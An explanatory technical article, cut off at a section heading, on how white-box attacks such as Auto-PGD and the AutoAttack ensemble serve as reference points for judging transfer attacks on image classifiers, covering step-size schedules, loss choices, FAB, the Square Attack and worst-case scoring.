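# AutoAttack and Auto-PGD as Reference Points for Judging Transfer Attacks

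## What do white-box and transfer attacks each measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. In a well-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting its pixels by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record.

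An attack is a procedure for making adversarial examples. A white-box attack computes them from the weights and gradients of the target model, the model whose robustness is in question. A transfer attack computes them on a different model and then tries them on the target, whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. Researchers commonly judge transfer attacks against two white-box attacks, Auto-PGD and the AutoAttack ensemble built around it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced both.

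### A wrong label within a fixed distance

The formal definition in Croce and Hein runs as follows. A classifier g gives an image K scores, one per class, and picks the class with the highest score. Take an image x that g correctly assigns to class c. Then z is an adversarial example for g at x if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

The first condition requires a wrong label, and the second requires z to be close to the original. The third keeps z a valid image, with all d of its pixel values between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The distance is usually a norm of z − x, most often the maximum norm (written ℓ∞), which is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. Under that norm, the attacker may alter every pixel at once, as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε.

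The usual budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. The public leaderboard for robust classifiers described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) uses these budgets. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each value by up to eight steps or four steps. A change this small is meant never to alter what the picture shows. A budget of 0.5 would defeat this purpose because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out, it lets the attacker turn any image into a plain grey square.

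The budget is one part of the threat model, the stated limits on the attacker. Croce and Hein use "threat model" to mean only the set of allowed images, while Carlini and colleagues include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The wider definition is more useful for comparing attacks because a white-box attacker and a transfer attacker can have the same goal and budget and differ only in what they know. Evaluations of defences normally give the attacker full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle in security engineering that a system should stay safe even when its design is public.

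Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly at every point the budget allows. An image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels even one of those points, including the original, unperturbed image. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which still evaluates with AutoAttack, defines the measured version as the number of correctly classified samples that the attack fails to make the model misclassify, divided by the total number of samples.

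### Following the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A white-box attack leaves the weights θ alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the full budget in its bad direction:

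$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where y is the correct label. Their explanation of why so crude a step works starts from a linear model with n weights of average size m. Pushing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The maximum norm of the push stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the shift grows with n, so a large image offers a great deal of room for small changes that add up. Networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to hurt them. With ε at 0.25 it fooled one network on 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

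Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For the maximum norm that is simple clipping: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. The search usually begins at a random point inside the region. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; it is descent on the negative loss.)

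Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack and also put it to use in a defence. Adversarial training, as they formulate it, looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization by attacking the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model on the resulting images. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's measured robustness depended on the attack. When each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255, the same network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

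### Borrowing another model's gradient

A transfer attacker has no gradient of the target to follow. The attacker picks or trains a surrogate model, runs an attack such as PGD on it with full access, and submits the finished images to the target. Papers also call the surrogate a substitute or source model. (Croce and Hein's phrase "surrogate function" is a different matter: it refers to the loss that an attack maximises in place of the misclassification itself.)

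Adversarial examples transfer between models because models that learn the same task tend to respond to similar changes in the image. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss changes by roughly the inner product of δ with the target's own gradient. If the attacker sets each component of δ from the sign of the surrogate's gradient, that component raises the target's loss where the two gradients agree in sign and lowers it where they disagree, so the attack gains if agreement outweighs disagreement. Goodfellow and colleagues thought their linear account explained why one example can fool models with different architectures and training sets. Mądry and colleagues found that as they enlarged their networks, the gradients of surrogate and target became less correlated and transferred examples did less damage. The attacker also has no way to correct a misleading direction during a transfer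 attack. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) traces the failures of transfer attacks to cases where the surrogate's gradient leads into a region that the target still classifies correctly.

Unlike a pure transfer attack, a query attack submits images to the target and uses the outputs to improve the example. The simplest version estimates the gradient by nudging each pixel value up and down and comparing the losses. An ImageNet picture has around 270,000 values, so a single estimate of the full gradient would take over half a million queries, and practical methods sample random directions instead. The literature calls both transfer and query attacks "black-box", even though they require very different access to the target. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and Berard, 2020) uses "non-interactive" for the strict case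 in which the attacker cannot query the target at all. Some methods are hybrids, such as the one Cheng and colleagues propose, which starts from a surrogate's gradient and refines it with queries. Its results are weak evidence of how well examples transfer without queries.

The choice of surrogate strongly affects the result. Against the CIFAR-10 network above, seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when Mądry and colleagues ran it directly on the target. The same attack left 64.2% when they ran it on an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images. Accuracy with no attack was 87.3%. A PGD variant with a different loss and thirty steps also gave different results, leaving 46.8% in the white-box setting and 78.7% when run on the independent copy. A transfer figure therefore depends on the target, the surrogate and the algorithm. The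 86.0% figure mostly reflects a poor surrogate, and it would be a mistake to read it as the network's robustness. According to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published comparisons have made this mistake on a larger scale. When attackers could use defended surrogates as well as undefended ones, the expected loss of accuracy grew by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

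### Why every attack gives an upper bound

A white-box accuracy figure does not depend on a surrogate, but it is still not the exact robust accuracy. Computing that would require determining, for each image, whether any allowed change causes a misclassification. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so a single image can have about 10^3780 allowed versions, too many to check one by one. More efficient exact methods do not scale to large networks either, and Croce and colleagues note that under the usual norms the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

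An attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations. If it finds an adversarial example, the model is certainly not robust on that image. If it finds none, one may still exist. The accuracy a model keeps under an attack, whether white-box or transfer, is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no adversarial example exists near some images, but these bounds are often well below the true robust accuracy.

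*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how loose an upper bound can be. It re-examined nine defences from one conference, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

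A perfect white-box search would find an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget, so no transfer attack under the same budget could leave the target with lower accuracy. If a transferred image fools the target, an adversarial example exists for that input, and the perfect search would also find one. Carlini and colleagues call white-box attacks "a strict super-set of black-box attacks" because a person who holds the target's weights can ignore them and do whatever an outsider does.

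Real white-box attacks are heuristics and have no such guarantee. PGD climbs only to a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is some reason to trust it. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. Croce and Hein later identified PGD's fixed step size as one cause of failure, so Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically.

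Suppose the target classifies ten images correctly and we know which of them have an adversarial example within the budget, though in practice nobody would know this.

| Images | Adversarial example exists | White-box attack succeeds | Transfer attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4–5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | no |
| 8–10 | no | no | no |
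| **Accuracy left** | **30%** | **50%** | **60%** |

The true robust accuracy is 30%, and both attacks overstate it. The white-box attack is ten points ahead on average, but it missed image 6, which the transfer attack broke. Only an image-by-image comparison would reveal this. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks lowers the estimate to 40%, a better bound than either attack gives alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of count. The estimate is still too high because both attacks missed image 7. If the white-box attack had also failed on images 4 and 5, it would have left robust accuracy at 70%, and the transfer attack would have had the better average.

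Transfer attacks do sometimes beat white-box attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network and attacked it with their one-step method. The error rate was 17.9% on examples computed on the network itself and 19.6% on examples from an older, undefended network. Mądry and colleagues recorded a smaller gap, also on MNIST. The one-step attack left their defended network with 95.6% accuracy when computed on that network and 95.4% when transferred from a different architecture. White-box PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced the same network's accuracy to 89.3%, lower than any transfer attack they tried. The one-step attack was weak, so a transfer method would have earned little credit for beating it.

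### Two senses of "adaptive"

An adaptive attack is one that a person redesigns after studying a particular defence. For example, some defences clean each image with a denoising filter that gradients cannot pass through. Athalye and colleagues run the real filter to compute the model's output, but when they compute the gradient they treat the filter as if it left the image unchanged, which is nearly true of a denoiser. This trick might be useless against a different defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already undergone some adaptive evaluation, and concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated".

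Auto-PGD is automated. Croce and Hein describe its "adaptive behaviour" because it adjusts its step size to the progress of the search and the number of iterations available, but researchers do not redesign it for each model. A paper that reports an "adaptive" evaluation using only Auto-PGD has therefore not met the standard that Tramèr and colleagues set. The term "defence-specific adaptive attack" avoids confusion between the two meanings.

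Croce and Hein call their method Auto-PGD, or APGD, which is also written A-PGD. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) expands the abbreviation to "Automated PGD". The A does not stand for "adaptive", and Adaptive Auto Attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, is a separate method.

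## How does Auto-PGD search for an adversarial example?

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that the person running the attack has to choose. Auto-PGD starts with steps long enough to cross the whole allowed region and shortens them when the search stops making progress.

### The trouble with a fixed step

Croce and Hein identify three weaknesses in standard PGD: it uses a fixed step size, it does not account for the number of iterations available, and it does not adjust to whether the search is succeeding.

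A fixed step can keep the search from reaching the best point even when the loss has only one peak. Suppose the attack changes a single pixel value, measured in units of 1/255, and the loss is highest at a change of +3. Starting at 0 with a step of 2, the search moves to +2 and then to +4, where the gradient points back, so it alternates between +4 and +2 until the attack ends. Under the maximum norm, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps do not get shorter near the peak. Halving the step to 1 would let the search reach +3.

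Steps can also be too short. Ten steps of ε/25 cover at most 40% of the perturbation budget, while the one-step attack uses all of it. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) ran ten-step PGD with five step sizes, from 0.005 to 0.10, on classifiers for cybersecurity data. The attack grew stronger with every increase in step size, but beat the one-step attack only at steps of 0.05 and above. A reader who saw only the smaller steps could conclude that ten steps are worse than one.

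Running PGD for more iterations does little to make up for a poorly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 iterations on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss generally rose for a few iterations and then levelled off. Very small steps delayed the plateau but did not lead to better results. A defence that survives 1,000 steps of PGD may therefore have faced an attack that stopped improving early.

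### A single update

In the formulas for Auto-PGD, η is the step size, f is the loss as a function of the image, and Π is again the projection onto the allowed region. The letter α, which stood for the step size in the PGD formula, now stands for a weight. Under the maximum norm, each iteration computes

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

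The point z is where ordinary PGD would go next. With α = 0.75, Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move as momentum.

In this example, ε is 8/255 and the step size is 16/255. One pixel value has a current change of +2 and a previous change of −2, again in units of 1/255. If the gradient is positive, the step leads to +18, and the projection cuts this back to z = +8. The new change is 2 + 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.5. If the gradient is negative, z is −8 and the new change is 2 − 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = −4.5.

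Momentum has little effect on a pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign, and away from the limits its moves settle at the full step size η. If the gradient flips sign at every iteration, the moves settle at only 0.6η, because momentum from the previous move partly cancels each new step. Croce and Hein include momentum because the early steps are so large that the search benefits from keeping part of its previous direction.

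The early steps have size 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value, so a step from anywhere in the range reaches one of its two ends. The first step starts from a random point in the allowed region, and no earlier move affects it, so it sends practically every pixel value to one of its limits, as the one-step attack does. The search then covers the whole region in large jumps between distant images.

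### When the step size halves

Auto-PGD reviews its progress at a series of checkpoints and halves the step size if progress has been poor. The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations N, which the user sets in advance. Checkpoint j falls at iteration ⌈p_j N⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The fraction p_j is the sum of the first j interval lengths, d₁ + … + d_j, which follow the rule

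$$d_1 = 0.22, \qquad d_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\; d_j - 0.03).$$

The first review comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. The search therefore has a long initial period to explore the region with large steps, then more frequent chances to concentrate on a promising part of it.

At each checkpoint, either of two conditions is enough to halve the step size:

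1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss above its value one step earlier. Croce and Hein call this threshold ρ.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. A search that repeatedly raises the loss for four steps and then returns to its starting point on the fifth increases the loss on 80% of its steps without finding a better point.

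The schedule below is for an attack with 100 iterations and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column assumes that the step size starts at 16/255 and halves at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint at iteration | Steps since the last checkpoint | Condition 1 halves the step if this many or fewer raised the loss | Step size afterwards, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 16 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 14 | 4 |
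| 57 | 16 | 11 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 7 | 1/2 |
| 87 | 7 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 93 | 6 | 4 | 1/8 |
| 99 | 6 | 4 | 1/16 |

Eight halvings would reduce the step from 16/255 to one sixteenth of 1/255, although the last one comes too late to have much effect. The attack can make changes this small because it works with unrounded numbers, though an image file cannot store them. A search that keeps making progress has fewer halvings and ends with a larger step. The software tracks each image separately, so two images in the same batch can have different step sizes.

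Whenever the step size halves, the search also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search near the best point found. This return differs from a random restart, which begins a new run from another random point. Users can add random restarts to Auto-PGD, as they can to ordinary PGD.

Auto-PGD's step-size schedule scales with the total number of iterations, N. A 1,000-iteration run stopped after 100 iterations would still be using the initial step size of 2ε, so it differs from a full 100-iteration run. In Croce and Hein's experiments, runs with more iterations increased the loss more slowly at first but reached higher final values. On the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every iteration count they tried, from 25 to 1,000, and almost always produced a lower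 robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein fixed all these constants, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still gives the same starting step and 75% threshold in 2026. Unlike the published algorithm, the implementation in *apgd eval*, which builds on the AutoAttack package, also halves the step when exactly 75% of the steps raised the loss. In a 100-iteration run, this can change the outcome only at iteration 57, where the check covers 16 steps and 12 successes are exactly 75%.

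### What the search maximises

A gradient attack cannot maximise misclassification directly, because an image is either misclassified or not and there is no slope to follow. It maximises a loss instead, and the choice of loss can matter far more than the step size. All the losses below depend on the logits z₁, …, z_K, the class scores that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities:

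$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is also the usual choice for PGD. For an image with correct class y,

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}.$$

Cross-entropy loss rises as the network's confidence in the correct class falls, but a misclassified image can have a lower loss than a correctly classified one. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the first class is correct. The network classifies the image correctly, and the cross-entropy is 1.08. With probabilities of 0.44, 0.55 and 0.01, it misclassifies the image, but the cross-entropy is only 0.82. The code for Auto-PGD therefore stores misclassified images separately from the image with the highest loss.

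Cross-entropy has a more serious problem when the network is very confident. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If p_y is close to 1, all the weights in this sum are close to 0. In exact arithmetic this would not hurt an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, but computers round extremely small numbers to zero, so the attack can lose the signs it needs.

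Carlini and Wagner proposed a margin loss in 2017 that compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

This is negative when the network is right and positive when it is wrong, so it corresponds directly to the decision. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their own alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by another difference between logits:

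$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves DLR unchanged, and so does multiplying every logit by the same positive number. Neither operation changes the network's decision.

To see the difference, suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 5, with the first class correct, and all three are then multiplied by 100.

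| | Logits 10, 8, 5 | Logits 1000, 800, 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | correct | correct |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.876 | 1 after rounding |
| Weight of the correct class in the cross-entropy gradient | −0.124 | 0 after rounding |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 |

After the multiplication, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent a number that small, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero. The network's predictions and adversarial examples are unchanged, but because of this gradient masking, an attack on cross-entropy has no gradient to follow.

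Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant restored a usable gradient and made robust accuracy much lower. In a separate test with the original logits, Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD all left 78.94% robust accuracy when they used cross-entropy, compared with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. PGD on the Carlini-Wagner margin reduced robust accuracy to 40.21%, a difference that no choice of step size could have revealed.

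The denominator of DLR also affects the direction of the search. While the network still classifies the input correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it approaches 0 when the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. Maximising DLR therefore tends to raise the logit of one rival class until it exceeds that of the correct class. The formula needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit.

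A targeted version of the loss pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant. Suppose the logits are 10, 8, 5 and 3, and the target is the third class. With the old denominator, the loss would be −(10 − 5)/(10 − 5) = −1. It would stay at −1 after any small change to the image, so its gradient would be zero. With the new denominator, the loss is −5/6 and changes as the target's logit changes. This version needs at least four classes.

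### Auto-PGD against PGD on 43 models

Croce and Hein attacked 43 published models with Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD to separate the effect of the step-size schedule from that of the loss. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Croce and Hein repeated the comparison for each loss, giving every attack 100 iterations and five restarts, and counted the models on which Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions.

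| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD came out ahead | Average robust accuracy: Auto-PGD | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | PGD with momentum, step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% | 54.70% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% | 50.25% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% | 49.47% |

The cross-entropy count includes two ties. Croce and Hein quote averages for the ε/4 setting because it was most often the best PGD version. Their results for individual models give a slightly lower average for the 2ε setting, and Auto-PGD's advantage over that setting is less than one percentage point under every loss.

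On many models the margin was even smaller. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 44.56% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 44.81% under the best PGD version. But finding the best PGD version for each model means running all six, because nobody knows in advance which will work best. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Shafahi and colleagues, the six versions left accuracy between 43.63% and 48.83%, and the largest step without momentum was the worst choice. On a defence by Zhang and Xu, they left accuracy between 62.52% and 71.77%, and the same setting was the best. Auto-PGD's main practical benefit is that it usually matches or beats a well-chosen step size without anyone having to choose it.

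With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lost to PGD on 11 models. The gap was below 0.1 percentage points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six, where PGD without momentum at a constant step of 2ε won each time. The gap was largest on the defence by Zhang and Xu, which had 69.36% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.52% under PGD. With the other two losses, PGD also won by more than one point only where the 2ε step was the best setting.

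Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so badly that its gradient is a poor guide. PGD with such a large step then works as "an informed random search", trying widely separated images with some help from the gradient. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size, but on an irregular loss fewer than three quarters of the steps are likely to be improvements, so the first condition would halve the step size repeatedly and confine the search to a small area. This would explain why a rule that helps on most models does harm on these. Auto-PGD also overestimates robustness when a classifier's output jumps abruptly as the image changes, because the gradient at one point then gives little information about the output beyond the jump.

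The choice of loss affected results much more than the step-size rule did. A CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues kept more than 85% accuracy under every attack that used the cross-entropy loss. With either the Carlini-Wagner or the DLR loss, the best PGD version reduced its accuracy to 0.47%. In Croce and Hein's model-by-model comparison, the Carlini-Wagner loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They prefer DLR because its bad cases are milder. Cross-entropy remains useful against classifiers with random components. It lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, so the example is more likely to still be misclassified when the output changes randomly.

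Later attacks have improved on Auto-PGD, though not by much on ordinary robust models. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) replaced Auto-PGD's update with one that builds each search direction partly from earlier directions. When both attacks used five restarts per model, the new one had the higher attack success rate on ten of 11 robust CIFAR-100 models, by at most 1.01 percentage points.

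### The iteration count is still a choice

Auto-PGD removes the need to preset the step size, but the user must still choose the number of iterations. Croce and Hein call this number the one free variable, and the checkpoint schedule cannot be set without it. *SDM* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that Auto-PGD removes the need to preset both. In practice, a user also has to choose the loss and the number of restarts, or accept the software's defaults.

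The default number of iterations varies widely between implementations. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100 iterations at a time, and *apgd eval* has the same default. Torchattacks, a popular library of attacks, defaults to a single run of 10 iterations with cross-entropy, and its targeted version also defaults to 10 iterations. With so few iterations, the long exploratory phase mostly disappears. The Torchattacks code first checks whether to halve the step size after two steps and then checks after every step, so a single step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve it.

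Each iteration requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The Torchattacks default therefore uses about 10 passes of each kind per image, while the runs in the 43-model comparison could use about 500. Papers call both versions "APGD", but the same transfer attack will look stronger when compared with the 10-iteration version.

Giving attacks the same number of iterations does not guarantee a fair comparison, because some use several forward and backward passes per iteration, for example through restarts or an internal search for good settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore limited the total number of passes when testing 102 attack implementations. It measures how close each attack comes to the smallest successful perturbations that any tested attack found.

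Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that Auto-PGD was among the few attacks that consistently did well in their benchmark, but that its score depended on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, the version in the AdvLib library achieved 90.9% of the best possible score, while the version in ART achieved 26%. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that compares a transfer attack with Auto-PGD should therefore name the implementation, the loss, and the numbers of iterations and restarts.

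## What does AutoAttack add to Auto-PGD?

When Auto-PGD fails to find an adversarial example for an image, the model may be robust there, or the gradient may have been a poor guide. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks that search differently, FAB and the Square Attack. The combined attack, AutoAttack, has fixed settings, so nobody has to tune it for a new model. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

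The standard version runs its components in this order:

| Component | What it searches for | Most work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | a higher cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | a higher DLR loss for one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | the smallest change that produces a given wrong class | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
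| Square Attack | a better loss through random changes to square patches | 5,000 queries |

An image that survives all four has withstood 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

### Nine target classes

An untargeted attack pursues whichever wrong class currently looks most promising, and it can spend a whole run on one whose score never overtakes that of the correct class. The targeted components try, in turn, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

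Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD, giving the untargeted attacks five random restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy more than the untargeted attacks on 35 of 36 models. The largest gap was on a defence by Kim and Wang, where accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted attack and 35.93% under targeted attack. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since attacking nine targets takes more iterations than five restarts. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better, but the Square Attack did at least as well as either.

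The cross-entropy component remains untargeted because researchers commonly use it that way and because it gave the best results against models with random components.

### FAB and the nearest boundary

Auto-PGD searches for any misclassified image within the perturbation budget, while FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the misclassified image closest to the original. AutoAttack then checks whether that image is within the budget.

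Let c be the correct class and t the target class. The model switches from preferring c to preferring t where the difference between their logits, h(x) = z_c(x) − z_t(x), reaches zero. In a neural network this boundary is curved, and its nearest point is hard to find. FAB replaces it with a flat approximation around the current image x⁽ⁱ⁾:

$$h(x^{(i)}) + \nabla h(x^{(i)}) \cdot (z - x^{(i)}) = 0.$$

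The nearest point on a flat boundary is easy to calculate. Under the maximum norm, and leaving aside the limits on valid pixel values, its distance from the current image is

$$\frac{|h(x^{(i)})|}{\|\nabla h(x^{(i)})\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the entries in the gradient.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the correct class leads by 0.8, and the gradient of that lead is (30, 10). Lowering both values by 0.02 reduces the lead by 0.02 × 30 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.8, which brings it to zero. Each value changes by about 5/255, which is within a budget of 8/255.

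The real boundary usually lies elsewhere, so FAB repeats the calculation from a new point. At each iteration, it projects both the current image and the original onto the flat boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search close to the original. Whenever it reaches a misclassified image, it records the image if it is the closest to the original so far, moves part of the way back towards the original and continues.

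FAB works with logits directly, so it avoids the vanishing cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both h and its gradient by 100, so the calculated distance stays the same. On the CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, whose large logits made cross-entropy attacks fail, targeted FAB reduced accuracy to 40.73%. FAB still depends on gradients and fails when they give no useful information about the boundary.

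Targeting also makes FAB practical on datasets with many classes. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at each iteration, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version works on one boundary at a time, so with nine targets its time and memory use do not depend on the number of classes.

### The Square Attack does without gradients

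The Square Attack is a random search. It picks a square region of the image, changes the colours inside it at random and clips the result to the perturbation budget. It keeps the change only if the loss, computed from the model's scores, improves. The squares begin at about 80% of the image's area and shrink over time. AutoAttack uses a schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so it never reaches the smallest squares.

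This is a small number of queries, since estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image once would take 6,144. Random search can make progress with fewer because it only needs to find changes that help, not measure the effect of every pixel value.

The Square Attack, AutoAttack's fourth component, is a query attack because it uses only the target model's outputs. AutoAttack is therefore not purely white-box, although an evaluator with the model's weights can run all of it. A researcher who wants a reference based only on gradients has to leave out the Square Attack.

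The Square Attack is usually the weakest component of AutoAttack on robust CIFAR-10 models. On the most robust one that Croce and Hein tested, it left 66.63% accuracy, compared with 59.54% for targeted Auto-PGD. But on all nine of their MNIST models, it left the lowest accuracy or tied for the lowest.

### Worst-case scoring

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if at least one component breaks it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang, the four components run separately left 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% of the images unbroken, in the order of the table above. Only 26.93% remained unbroken after all four. The average of the four results is 48.8%, which is the expected result for an attacker who picks one component at random and never tries another.

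To save time, AutoAttack passes an image to the next component only if the previous ones failed to break it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues correctly classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduces this to 4,475, and the other three components together reduce it to 4,404. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first 100 iterations. AutoAttack spends most of its computing time on images it never breaks, so it is slower on robust models, where more images reach the later components.

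Running the components in sequence also makes the later ones look weaker than they are. On the same network, FAB alone would leave 4,475 images correctly classified, as many as Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. When FAB runs third, it and the Square Attack together break at most 24 more images, because Auto-PGD has already broken most of the ones they could break. The AutoAttack software can also run every component on every image, which gives separate results but takes more computation.

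### The 2020 evaluation of 49 models

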